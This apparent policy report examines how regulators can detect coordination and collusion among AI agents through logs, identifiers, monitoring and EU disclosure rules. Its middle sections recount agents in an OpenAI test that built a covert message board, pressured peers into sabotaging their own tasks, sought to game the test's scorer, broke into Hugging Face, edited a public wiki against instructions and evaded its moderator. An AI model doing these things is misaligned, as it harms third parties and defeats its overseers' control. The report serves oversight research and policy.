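# How regulators can see coordination between AI agents: logging, monitoring and disclosure requirements

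## AI agents, the ways they communicate, and what regulators can see

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, with limited human supervision. A system that searches for flights, pays for one and enters it in a calendar is an agent, but a chatbot that writes a packing list is not. OpenAI released its first agent, Operator, in January 2025. It ordered groceries, reserved restaurant tables and booked flights by typing and clicking in a web browser. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) compares language models to copilots and agents to autopilots.

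Agents now also exchange messages, divide up work and make deals with one another, often across companies, and some adjust to each other without exchanging messages. This matters to regulators because a group of agents can do harm that nobody would find by examining its members one at a time, and because each company involved usually has a record of only its own part. Regulators need what *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) calls visibility, which is information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used.

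The word "agent" is vague, so a rule's definition affects which systems it covers. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. To qualify, a system had to work with little oversight, be able to make at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions, be able to change things on a computer as well as talk, and handle many kinds of loosely specified tasks. That test suits a catalogue of general-purpose products, but a regulator who copied it would leave out pricing programs, which do one narrow job and can still coordinate with each other. A wider definition would cover them, though it would also cover a good deal of ordinary software.

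### One booking, from start to finish

Suppose a customer asks a travel company's AI agent for a flight from Lisbon to Berlin on Friday for under 200 euros. The travel company is the agent's deployer because it provides the agent to its customers. The firm that built the underlying language model is the developer. One company can be both.

The agent first checks the customer's calendar, a tool it calls through an agent protocol. An agent protocol is a shared technical format that agents use to call tools or other agents. This agent uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024 to connect AI applications with outside systems (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). An MCP call is a short piece of structured text containing the kind of request, the name of the tool and details such as the date. In the July 2026 version, every request also includes the name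 and version of the software that sent it, according to the project's release notes (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The standard fields in the project's example do not include the customer's or the deployer's name.

Friday is free. The travel company does not sell tickets itself, so its agent turns to a booking agent that another company runs. For this it uses Agent2Agent (A2A), a second protocol, which Google published in April 2025. MCP covers how an agent uses a tool, and A2A covers how one agent delegates work to another. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, reduces A2A to four objects, and all four turn up in the booking:

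1. The travel agent fetches the booking agent's Agent Card, a file at a fixed place on the booking company's website that gives the agent's name, its skills, where to reach it and how to log in.
2. It sends a Message with the route, the day and the price limit.
3. The booking agent opens a Task, which has an identification number and a state. The state moves from "submitted" to "working". The only flight under the limit leaves at six in the morning, so the booking agent changes the state to "input required" and asks whether that is acceptable. The travel agent puts the question to the customer and sends back the answer under the same task number.
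4. The booking agent buys the ticket, marks the task "completed" and returns an Artifact, in this case the confirmation. The travel agent tells the customer the flight is booked.

The travel company cannot tell from this exchange what happened inside the booking agent. The agent may have queried ten airlines or one, passed part of the job to a third agent, or favoured an airline that pays commission. This opacity is by design, as an early version of Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* states the aim that agents should cooperate "without needing access to each other's internal state". The choice makes commercial sense, since firms will not join a network that exposes their models and methods to every partner. It also means that the customer, who sees one chat window, cannot know that a second company's agent chose the flight.

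Ghumare points out that an A2A agent may answer a simple request with a single message and never open a task, which leaves no task number to follow. MCP's July 2026 version standardizes the names of trace identifiers, small labels that travel with a call, so that one trace can follow a request from the first application through to whatever systems the tool calls. But the same version starts to retire MCP's own logging feature and points developers to outside record-keeping tools. Each company along the path decides whether to store the labels.

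### Four channels, and who sees them

A channel is any route by which one agent's behaviour can change another's. Agents can send each other plain-language messages, which a person with access could read. They can send structured data through protocols such as MCP and A2A, as in the calendar call above. They can send latent messages, which pass between models as lists of internal numbers rather than words. They can also influence each other through actions, as when one agent changes a price, a file or a bid and another sees the change and responds.

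The channels overlap in practice, because an A2A message may contain text, structured data, a link or raw bytes. A rule requiring companies to keep "all protocol messages" would therefore not guarantee that anyone can read them.

What each party can see depends mostly on whose computers do the work. Chan and colleagues observe that a deployer can by default see all inputs and outputs of the agents it runs, while a tool provider sees only the requests that reach its service. In the table, "platform" means the service where agents meet or act, such as a marketplace, a tool's website or one of the message boards where agents posted to each other in 2026.

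| Channel | Developer | Deployer | Platform | Outsider | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain-language messages | If it hosts the model | Its own agents' side | If they pass through it | Only if public | On request, or after a report |
| Structured data through protocols | If it hosts the model | Its own agents' side | Calls to its own service | No | On request, or after a report |
| Latent messages | Numbers only, if it hosts the models | Numbers only, if it runs the models | Rarely, and numbers only | No | No routine access |
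| Actions others observe | Little | Its own agents' actions | All actions on its service | Public ones, such as prices | Public ones, and others on request |

The first two rows follow Chan and colleagues fairly closely. The last two are inferred from who runs the machines, and some contracts will create exceptions. A party that can see data may not keep it. Some cloud companies sell business customers a promise not to store their inputs and outputs, although Chan and colleagues noted in 2024 that Google's version still kept them for 72 hours.

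Developers that host their own models may be able to see more agent activity than anyone else. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 agents they studied ran on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. Traffic from rival travel companies could therefore pass through the same developer's servers. Contracts and privacy law determine whether the developer may look at that traffic or connect one customer's traffic with another's.

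Regulators see the least. *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Nugteren) describes fragmented visibility in Europe, where each provider examines the interactions its own system takes part in, no mechanism exists for pooling the findings, and no single authority gets the whole picture after something goes wrong. Regulators have standing access to records in some fields, but nothing comparable covers agents that book flights. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, for example, collects identifying information on traders above a certain size so that it can add up their positions across accounts and brokers.

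### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

Chan and colleagues set out three ways to fill that column, and most later proposals build on them.

An agent identifier shows that an AI agent is involved in an interaction, and a stronger form also shows which agent it is. Its designer must decide which outputs carry it, who can see it and how specific it is. A request to a website could carry the identifier in its header, but text or images would need a watermark, which a determined user can often remove. The identifier can also link to information such as safety test results, past incidents, the agent's goal and the people answerable for it. Chan and colleagues call that bundle an agent card, and it would hold much more than the A2A file of the same name. A regulator who received complaints about a scam could use this information to match the identifier on the payments to a deployer, then ask the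 deployer to investigate or shut the agent down.

Requiring agents to identify their owners raises privacy concerns, because an agent that does a person's shopping holds detailed information about that person's life. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) argues that agents should tell the platforms they use who they are and whom they act for, but allows that in some cases an agent could show that somebody has authorised it without naming the person. This would let a platform filter out unauthorised agents. An investigator who wants to know whether two agents belong to the same owner would need a further way to identify the owner.

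Real-time monitoring automatically checks agents' behaviour while it happens, without requiring anyone to store a log. Chan and colleagues compare it to a filter in a messaging app that deletes an abusive message immediately and keeps no copy. This makes monitoring easier to reconcile with customers' confidentiality, and it allows a deployer to stop an agent before the damage is done. It can only catch what the monitor recognises at that moment, though, so it works best for clear limits on spending, tools or data. Coordination is hard to detect this way because each agent's conduct may look harmless alone. Chan and colleagues suggest combining signals from several agents, for instance by raising a flag when their prices move together. This requires someone who can see all of those agents at once, which a deployer watching only its own agents cannot do.

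An activity log is a stored record of an agent's inputs, outputs and actions that investigators can study later. Deployers and tool providers can each keep one. The deployer's log shows how a tool affected the agent, while the tool provider's log shows what many agents did to the tool. Logs can reveal patterns that nobody thought to look for at the time. They are also the most intrusive of the three measures, and they cost more as they record more detail and cover longer periods. Some effects appear long after an agent has stopped running, and a user can start a new agent with the old one's memory, so a log that ends when the agent stops may end too soon.

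These measures work best when a company runs the agent as a service. A user who downloads a model and runs it on her own machines has no separate deployer overseeing her agent. Chan and colleagues propose that cloud companies could notice very large deployments, and that banks and other services could refuse agents without an identifier. They also warn that this would let a few firms observe much of society, and they do not recommend that governments immediately mandate any of the three measures.

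Companies have adopted little of the scheme, as far as the public can check. Staufer and colleagues report that most of the 30 agents in their index do not by default disclose to users or third parties that they are AI. They found no public information for 135 of 240 safety-related entries. Across the whole index, the gaps are concentrated in safety and in how agents interact with their surroundings. The researchers read documents and did not test the agents, so some firms may do more than they publish. A regulator without powers to demand documents would face the same limits.

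### Logs, disclosures and incident reports

Rules about AI involve three kinds of document that are easy to confuse. A log is a routine record that stays with the company. A disclosure is something the company tells users, business partners or the public, whether or not anything has gone wrong. An incident report describes a particular event, and a company or a witness sends it to an authority or a database.

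The customer in Lisbon would first see a disclosure. Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires companies to inform people that they are dealing with an AI system, and Nugteren notes that draft guidelines from May 2026 apply this to agents, including when they interact by taking actions. The customer would learn that the travel assistant is an AI, but she would not learn about the booking agent, because the draft does not address cases where several agents shape one result.

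Suppose two AI agents misunderstand each other and charge four hundred customers twice. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads, directly or indirectly, to harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. The double charging would plausibly qualify, and an incident report would describe what happened and to whom, but probably not why. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, point out that existing databases depend on voluntary and largely public information, which leaves out sensitive material such as an agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. They want reports to include some facts and companies to keep fuller records that investigators can request. *Open Problems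 in AI Incident Governance* (2026) adds that collecting reports does not reduce risk until someone analyses them, and that this analysis has barely begun for AI.

Incident reporting can also miss coordination because incidents are defined by harm. Agents that have developed shared habits but have not yet hurt anyone produce no incident. The OECD also defines hazards, events that could plausibly lead to an incident, but someone has to notice the shared habits before judging them hazardous.

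### Coordination and collusion

Agents coordinate when they adjust their actions in response to one another, whether by exchanging messages or by watching what the others do. The agents in the Lisbon booking coordinated throughout, and the customer wanted them to. Collusion is coordination that works against the people the agents should serve or the rules they should follow.

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, note that collusion has no universal definition and usually refers to secretive cooperation at somebody else's expense. Economists call it explicit when the parties communicate and tacit when they do not. Hammond and colleagues doubt that these concepts apply straightforwardly to AI, because it may make no sense to ascribe an intention to a simple trading program, existing law may not cover the program's behaviour, and the distinction between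 explicit and tacit is less clear when machines communicate in ways unlike ours. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) argues that it may be difficult even to establish that collusion exists.

One response is to judge collusion by its effects, so that investigators don't have to infer an agent's intent. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) treats coordination as collusion if at least one agent outside the group ends up strictly worse off. This test works in the paper's setting because every action there either harms others or leaves nobody worse off. It is less reliable in markets, where an airline that loses a booking to a competitor is also worse off, even if nobody colluded.

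Regulators need to distinguish useful coordination between AI agents from collusion before they can enforce any rules. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) calls this the boundary problem. Banning all coordination would prevent agents from arranging a travel booking, while permitting all of it would allow cartels. Regulators could wait for visible harm and work backwards, as competition authorities sometimes do, but high fares have many innocent causes and the records may be gone by then.

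Twelve AI travel agents from twelve companies could all use the same booking agent. They might agree to space out their requests to avoid overloading it, or they might agree to stop showing customers the cheapest fare. A log of only senders, receivers and times would look the same in both cases. To tell them apart, the regulator needs the content of the messages, which the booking company may hold, and the fares that customers saw before and after the agreement, which the twelve travel companies hold.

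## How coordination among agents becomes established before anyone outside notices

Twelve AI travel agents that share one booking agent cannot agree on anything until one leaves a message where another will find it. A single message is only contact, which usually ends when the agents finish their tasks. Coordination becomes established when it has lasting roles, rules and shared places to leave messages, and continues after the agents that began it have stopped.

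In July 2026, a group of AI agents at OpenAI largely established coordination in under three days, during a test on the company's own servers. Other OpenAI agents had already spent weeks exchanging messages on a public wiki that its human users had nearly abandoned. In both cases someone saw early signs, but the wiki's moderator took them for spam, and OpenAI's on-call staff advised that the test could continue.

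### Six steps and the sign each one leaves

The table shows how the twelve travel companies' agents could form an organisation, starting from a stray note, without the companies ever planning it. It also gives the trace that each step would leave for someone with access to the records.

| Step | Among the travel agents | Sign in the records |
|---|---|---|
| A shared place that persists | One agent leaves a note in the booking system's comments field, where it stays after the agent has finished | Stored entries that do nothing for the service |
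| Newcomers find it | Other companies' agents read the note during ordinary bookings and reply | A growing number of separate writers in one spot |
| Roles | One agent starts giving out jobs, such as watching a particular airline | Messages to named agents, with a few senders behind many of the requests |
| Rules | The agents settle on a word that means "leave this fare alone for now" | The same unusual words from agents that different companies run, and pauses after those words appear |
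| Handover | An agent whose budget is running out passes its notes to a new one | A large transfer, after which a new sender carries on the old one's work |
| Work that depends on it | The agents take on jobs that none of them could finish alone | Agents that neglect their own customers, and a standstill when the shared place goes down |

The steps overlap and don't always happen in this order. Early signs have ordinary explanations, such as a bug that leaves a stray note or a busy Friday that raises traffic. Later signs are harder to explain away, but hundreds of agents may be taking part by the time those signs appear.

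### The message board of July 2026

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. In the test, an agent gets a program with a known weakness and has to exploit it. From 7 July the company launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 95% of those that later joined the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, ran on an unreleased research model. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

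*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of what the agents did. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices with access to about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning and a copy of the messages. They took no fee, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models and could remove confidential details from what they published.

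All the agents could fetch software packages from the same internal store, which kept what they left in it. On the evening of 8 July, an agent calling itself PHASEONE10841 concluded that its task was impossible and started a message board in the store with a one-line request for ideas. Agents had started another board elsewhere in the store about five hours earlier, but PHASEONE10841 did not know about it. The newer board soon drew far more users.

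Much of this coordination seems to have come from agents seeking help with tasks they could not solve. OpenAI said in its technical report on the incident that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to take part.

Agents joined without being invited. Within three hours of the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and within six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953. The first request was so terse that an outsider could hardly have understood it, but other agents often understood such messages at once. Wijk and colleagues suggest that instances of the same model working on similar tasks shared enough context to fill the gaps. By the end of 13 July, some 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. The store listed these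 as about 1.2 million entries because agents split each file into hundreds or thousands of pieces, so counting entries would have greatly overstated how much the agents were communicating.

#### A successor, a chain of orders and recruiters

About ten hours after the first message, a new agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget. It asked for the founder's notes. The founder reasoned that the new agent could take over the research and posted a compressed file of findings and unfinished projects. The investigators call the successor PHASEONE[big] because OpenAI had them remove part of its name.

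The successor soon started assigning work. It sent roughly 20% of all assignments on 9 July and about 10% across all its active periods. By 11 July its share had dropped to about 5%, as other coordinators became busier. These figures are rough because the messages were sorted automatically.

Agents that received an assignment often passed parts of it to others. To see how far the successor's influence reached, the investigators picked 30 agents at random and traced where their assignments came from. Nine had at some point received work that started with the successor. With such a small sample, the true share could plausibly be between 15% and 50%, but even 15% would mean that one agent's plans reached well over a hundred others. A log that names only the immediate sender of each message would not show most of this influence, because many of the orders came through intermediaries.

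The successor also appointed recruiters, long-running agents that looked for others with little budget left and persuaded them to try experiments that could ruin their own tasks. Some recruiters applied pressure. One told an agent that its score was already lost, that its sacrifice would save hundreds, and that it should honour its commitment. Several volunteers crashed or ended their own runs, and the results went to the rest of the board. These sacrifices may be the most useful sign in the case for a regulator, because an agent that gives up its assigned task for a stranger's benefit is working for somebody other than its deployer, and the deployer's records can show that the task went undone.

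#### HOLD, VETO, owner and STOP

Hundreds of agents using the same tools got in each other's way, so they developed rules. The agent in charge of a shared item was called its owner. Agents used HOLD to ask others to leave something alone, VETO to block a proposed action, and STOP to call a halt.

The rules sometimes worked surprisingly well. In one team, the owner of a shared file stopped answering and the file disappeared. A teammate had a spare copy but hesitated because only the owner was allowed to write to the file. The teammate looked at how long another agent had waited in a similar case, announced a countdown, and restored the file when no one vetoed it. The owner later came back, thanked the teammate and agreed to leave the file alone.

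At other times the rules had little effect. One agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto, and went ahead when nobody answered. Another found that somebody had overwritten its work despite its HOLD. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*, agents also consulted one another about what was permissible. One proposed emailing a real person through an account it should not have had, a second vetoed this as social engineering, and the first obeyed. The agents thus acted as something like an authority for one another. Only a handful of the 1,200 agents considered alerting OpenAI to the board, and none did.

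Conventions spread among agents through repeated attempts. On the evening of 9 July an agent created a personal mailbox on the board and announced it, but no other agent used it. About five hours later a second agent, apparently unaware of the first attempt, created its own because the main list had become too long to read. Roughly eight hours after that a third agent set up a mailbox, and within minutes a fourth inspected it and copied the idea. By 13 July the investigators counted more than 19,000 messages that used mailboxes.

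On the morning of 13 July an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another's name. Agents then began to sign their messages with cryptographic signatures, codes that let a reader check that two messages came from the same sender. At least 19 agents published the keys needed to check their signatures, and they sent 429 signed messages before the end of the day. At least one agent acted on a signed order without checking the signature.

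#### From shared notes to a shared attack

In their larger projects, the agents looked for a general way to make the test's scoring system accept failed tasks. By 10 July some of them thought they might learn how the scoring worked from data on Hugging Face, and an agent posted login credentials it had found on the open internet. Early on 11 July an agent reported that it had obtained internal data from Hugging Face. Hundreds of others dropped their projects and joined in.

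About 700 agents took part in the attack, including over 90% of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand. By 16:00 on 11 July, about 65 hours after the first message, most of the board's traffic was about Hugging Face. Agents recognised in their reasoning that taking part was outside their assignment, but they joined because the results might help the board's research and because their peers were already doing it.

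At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped simultaneously, for reasons the investigators could not establish. By early that morning, all eleven agents they had identified as the attack's main coordinators were gone. Activity fell sharply, but a later wave of agents rediscovered the board after 13 July and adopted the first wave's signing convention. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found and used material that earlier agents had left in the store.

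### What OpenAI's staff saw before July

The July board was a second attempt. OpenAI traces the first to 12 May, when an agent in a training run could not reach a file it needed for its task and left a note in the store asking others to upload it. Other agents began finding such notes the next day and added their own. The notes grew into a message board, which the agents could use without special access because OpenAI had given them all the same credentials.

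OpenAI's own chronology gives five moments at which people could have recognised what was going on:

- Around 26 May an internal team observed an agent using the board and reaching the internet when it should not have.
- On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about unusual scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the store as an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the run.
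- Late on 4 July heavy agent traffic made the store unavailable. Responders who investigated on 5 July found that somebody had gained administrator-level control of it.
- On 6 July OpenAI switched to a rebuilt store, which erased the board, and it resumed testing on 7 July. Leaders responsible for incident response did not yet grasp that the board existed or why it mattered.
- On 19 July a tool flagged unusual account activity. The next day OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack and disabled 311 sections of the store that agents had used for messages.

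When OpenAI learned of the board depends on who counts as OpenAI. A team knew something in late May, responders knew it was a message board in late June, and the people with authority over the response understood this around 20 July. The alerts of 27 June and 19 July and the outage of 4 July concerned side effects such as scanning, account activity and server load, not agents talking to each other. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warnings that the company missed and failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

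The rebuild of 6 July removed the shared place, but the agents built another one two days later. OpenAI points out that the research model had been in training while the first board existed. In a later review, it found that agents had occasionally improvised channels during training, and that training had reinforced the habit. OpenAI also trains its models to divide up work through an official collaboration tool, and believes the habit probably grew out of that. If OpenAI is right, the coordination persisted in both the store and the model, and the rebuild cleared only the store. An inspector who checks that a company has closed a channel would also need to find out what the next model learned while the channel was open.

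### The German wiki

The second case took place in public. On 4 September 2026, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen reported finding about 18,000 posts from agents that described themselves as OpenAI's. Most were on DSE wiki, a German-language site for software developers that people had edited only 20 times in a decade. Willison (2026) summarised their timeline the same day in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*.

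The agents were answering research questions under time limits, usually five questions to a task. An agent had plenty of time for the first question, then a long pause, and then sometimes barely a minute for each of the rest. OpenAI intended the agents to read the web but not write to it. Many agents received questions that others had already answered, so a shared page of answers was valuable, especially if it revealed the next question.

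Agents tried to edit a public wiki on 11 May and first succeeded on 24 May, when they posted lists of useful links on DSE wiki. On 2 June a moderator noticed the links and deleted them as spam. This was a reasonable response, because the pages then showed little more than a shared place to post. Activity rose sharply on 16 June, and agents made some 13,000 edits in a week. They asked each other for answers, pooled results and shared techniques for getting past their limits. On 19 June they noticed that the moderator was deleting pages, warned each other and made backup copies, so they were now trying to preserve pages that the person responsible for the wiki was removing.

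The researchers also found that people using internet addresses registered to OpenAI's offices first viewed the agents' wiki pages on 21 June. The agents abruptly stopped posting on 22 June, apart from a short burst on 1 and 2 July. The researchers inferred that OpenAI had noticed and intervened, but they could not confirm this because they could not see the agents' reasoning or OpenAI's internal messages.

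OpenAI's documents do not show when it learned of the wiki. Its technical report of 26 August describes the May and July boards in detail but does not explicitly mention the wiki. Unnamed sources told Reuters, which Willison quotes, that OpenAI officials had known for weeks before the September publication and had kept it quiet, and that some people inside the company, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation. Both dates may be right if employees visited the pages in June and more senior people heard about it in the summer, but only OpenAI's internal records could show this.

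Others then searched for similar traces. The software developer Kenneth Russell DeGraff described some on at least ten other sites, in a report carried by Euronext. Byrd told Fortune (2026) that the new findings included activity before and after the period his group had first studied. By 10 September a volunteer group had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a high-school chemistry class's wiki, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Much of this has not been independently confirmed, and most finds consist of a handful of posts. OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki, and promised a framework for disclosing similar events.

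### How long it took each party to notice

The delays below run from the first successful post on each board to the day each party noticed.

| Who noticed | May board (first post 12 May) | July board (first message 8 July) | German wiki (first post 24 May) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site moderator | None, since OpenAI ran the store | None, since OpenAI ran the store | 2 June, 9 days, as spam |
| Developer's staff | About 26 May, 14 days | 19 July, 11 days, through a security alert | 21 June, 28 days, as inferred from visits |
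| Public | 5 August, 85 days | 21 July, 13 days, when OpenAI disclosed the attack | 4 September, 103 days |

Counting the wiki from the first attempt on 11 May would add 13 days to each of its figures. Responders identified the May board as a message board after 46 days. The board's public date is the day OpenAI described it at the Black Hat security conference.

The July board reached the public fastest because it had a victim. Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July and announced an intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026). OpenAI (2026) announced its agents' role on 21 July. The wiki harmed nobody as obviously, and it became public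 only when outside researchers disclosed it.

Even the short delays in detection are long compared with the pace of the agents. A successor was in charge of the July board after ten hours, and by 65 hours most of the board's traffic was devoted to an attack. The first alert that led anyone to the board came on its eleventh day.

Congress heard later still, and its own members took the first step in the public record. On 10 August, 20 days after OpenAI's announcement, 29 House Democrats wrote to ask how the company monitored agents during tests, according to Reuters' *US House Democrats seek answers from OpenAI, Anthropic over rogue AI agents*. They cited an earlier report that OpenAI had disconnected monitoring systems in some tests. OpenAI replied with a letter that described plans for closer monitoring and automated shutdown but did not supply a log of the attack, and Representative Greg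 Casar objected, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI developing automated shutdown capabilities for AI systems*. The narrative in OpenAI's technical report covers its contacts with Hugging Face and with the maker of the store's software, but includes no notice to Congress. Private briefings may have taken place, but none of these accounts gives a date on which OpenAI told Congress about the wiki.

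### How far two cases from one developer can be trusted

Both cases come from one company's training or testing, under unusual conditions. In July OpenAI had switched off safeguards that its customers' agents run with, many of the tasks were impossible, and thousands of near-identical agents shared one store. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software of its commercial products. It also believes that its commercial review system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. These are the company's own assessments and concern only break-ins, so they don't show how often agents in commercial use would start a message board and do nothing illegal with it.

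The wiki weakens the objection somewhat, because agents there communicated on the open web without first having to break out of a sealed test environment. Wijk and colleagues also note reports of improvised message boards in incidents involving other companies' agents. Still, nobody has published a comparable case among agents that different companies deploy for paying customers, and the speed observed in July comes from one model in one setting.

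It is also uncertain whether the coordination helped the agents. The investigators believe that the agents on the board reached some milestones that a single agent could not have reached, because certain experiments required one agent to take a loss so that others could learn from it. But by 13 July the agents had not found the general method they were looking for, and the investigators could not tell how much of the organising helped and how much distracted. Within hours the agents had worked out answers that OpenAI's scoring would have accepted. They did not submit them and stop there, because they wrongly believed the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them. Much of the organising that followed was an attempt to get around this supposed check.

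The investigators relied on AI systems to read most of the transcripts, and they warn that these systems may have exaggerated how impressive and coordinated the agents were. Agents had also altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts, though apparently only in small tests. The counts of agents and messages look solid because the investigators could trace almost any message back to its author, but judgments about how effective the organisation was deserve more caution. For regulators, it matters that the organisation broke into another company even though it wasted most of its effort.

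### The slower commercial route

Agents can also become established in the open, through business decisions that each make sense on their own. Tomasev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), mostly at Google DeepMind, describe where this could lead in *Virtual Agent Economies*. They use the term "sandbox economy" for a system in which agents trade and coordinate at a speed and scale that people cannot directly oversee. They classify these economies by origin, meaning whether somebody designed the economy or it emerged by itself, and by permeability, meaning how easily effects pass between the agents' economy and the human one. A sealed simulation in which agents trade play money is impermeable, while an economy in which agents spend customers' euros on airline seats is highly permeable.

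*Virtual Agent Economies* argues that current trends lead towards a highly permeable economy that nobody designed. Such an economy would allow coordination on an unprecedented scale, but also systemic economic risk and greater inequality. OpenAI's store also turned out to be permeable, although the company meant it to be sealed.

A travel company could get there in a few years without any dramatic decision:

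1. Its agent compares fares, and an employee makes each booking.
2. The employee approves nearly every suggestion, so the company lets the agent book anything under 200 euros by itself.
3. Suppliers' booking agents answer faster than their call centres, and the company sends them all its business.
4. The booking agents begin to negotiate changes and refunds with the travel agent, because doing so is cheaper than a phone call.
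5. The suppliers close their call centres, and the travel company no longer employs anyone who remembers how to book a group by hand.

All six steps from contact to establishment have counterparts among AI agents. The shared place is the protocol and the directory where agents find one another. Newcomers join because their customers and suppliers already have. Roles and rules develop in contracts and default settings. Handover happens whenever a company replaces a model with a newer one that takes over its memory and connections. After the fifth decision, the company's work depends on the arrangement, though no manager chose to depend on it.

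The signs here are also different, and include changes in the share of transactions that a person approves, the number of suppliers that still answer a phone, and the number of firms that would stop working if one popular agent failed. This information is in staffing plans and supplier contracts, where few people would think to look for evidence about AI. Each message may be proper, and there is no odd note in a software store.

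Work from 2026 makes parts of this plausible. Three model families are behind nearly every agent in Staufer and colleagues' index, so competitors may already depend on the same few suppliers. Nugteren describes fragmented visibility in Europe, so each firm could know its own dependence while nobody knows the total. Neither source shows that firms have reached the last of the five decisions. *Virtual Agent Economies* argues where trends lead but does not measure how far they have gone. Firms could stop at the second decision if booking mistakes turn out to be expensive.

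Dependence is also not a fault in itself. Airlines have depended on shared reservation systems for decades, and few travellers would want to go back to paper tickets. But a reservation system has a known operator and published terms, and a regulator can ask the operator to change them. When agents settle terms among themselves, a regulator may find that nobody in particular set the rules, much as nobody at OpenAI wrote the rules on the July board.

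Tomasev and colleagues want governments and companies to design agent markets before they grow, with auctions to share out scarce resources fairly and infrastructure to establish trust and accountability. But a market closed off from the real economy is less useful to its first members, because an agent that cannot pay a real airline cannot book a real flight. Companies have little reason to accept this separation if their competitors do not. A regulator that cannot require it could at least ask firms each year how long they could keep serving customers if their suppliers' agents went offline. A travel company whose answer falls from a month to an afternoon has passed the fifth decision, regardless of what its managers think they decided.

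## What companies must already record and report

People at OpenAI's offices apparently opened the agents' pages on the German wiki on 21 June 2026, and the public learned of the pages from outside researchers on 4 September. Any legal duty on the company to tell someone in between would have come from rules that legislators wrote for other problems. Europe has the most detailed rules on logs, three US states have passed rules on incident reports, and British regulators rely mainly on laws that predate AI agents. Most of these duties depend on what a system is used for or what harm it has caused, and several have not yet taken effect.

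### Logs under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, and whether a system is high-risk depends mostly on the job it does. Annex III lists high-risk jobs, including scoring credit applications, filtering CVs and deciding who receives healthcare benefits. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging*, a guide whose author is developing a logging tool, notes that the Act never mentions AI agents by name. The Lisbon flight booking is not on the Annex III list, so neither company involved would have to keep logs under these articles, but a recruitment agency whose agent filters CVs would. Suppose this agent asks a second company's agent to check each applicant's diploma.

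Article 12 requires the CV filter to allow the "automatic recording of events (logs) over the lifetime of the system", so an employee's handwritten notes do not count. The logs must serve three purposes: identifying when the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, helping its maker monitor it after sale, and helping the agency monitor it in use. The Act prescribes no format and, for most systems, no particular fields. The question to the diploma agent and the answer therefore must be logged only if they are relevant to one of these purposes. An answer that rejects a genuine diploma is clearly relevant, but a message in which the two agents agree on a private shorthand might not be until somebody recognises the shorthand as a risk.

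The legislators set more specific logging requirements for one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. Its logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result.

Article 13 requires the instructions that come with the system to describe, where relevant, how the agency can collect, store and interpret the logs. The "provider", the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, must write these instructions. The provider is often the developer of the underlying model, but a firm that builds a CV filter on somebody else's model becomes the provider of the filter.

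Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the deployer to keep the logs under their own control for at least six months. The German wiki became public in less time than that. In the diploma example, the agency must keep its side of the conversation, but the diploma company need not keep anything under these articles unless its own agent is also high-risk. Fines for breaches can reach 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

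Article 73 requires a provider to report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products, in the country where the incident happened. The Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to a death, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or serious harm to health, property or the environment. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after it becomes aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure.

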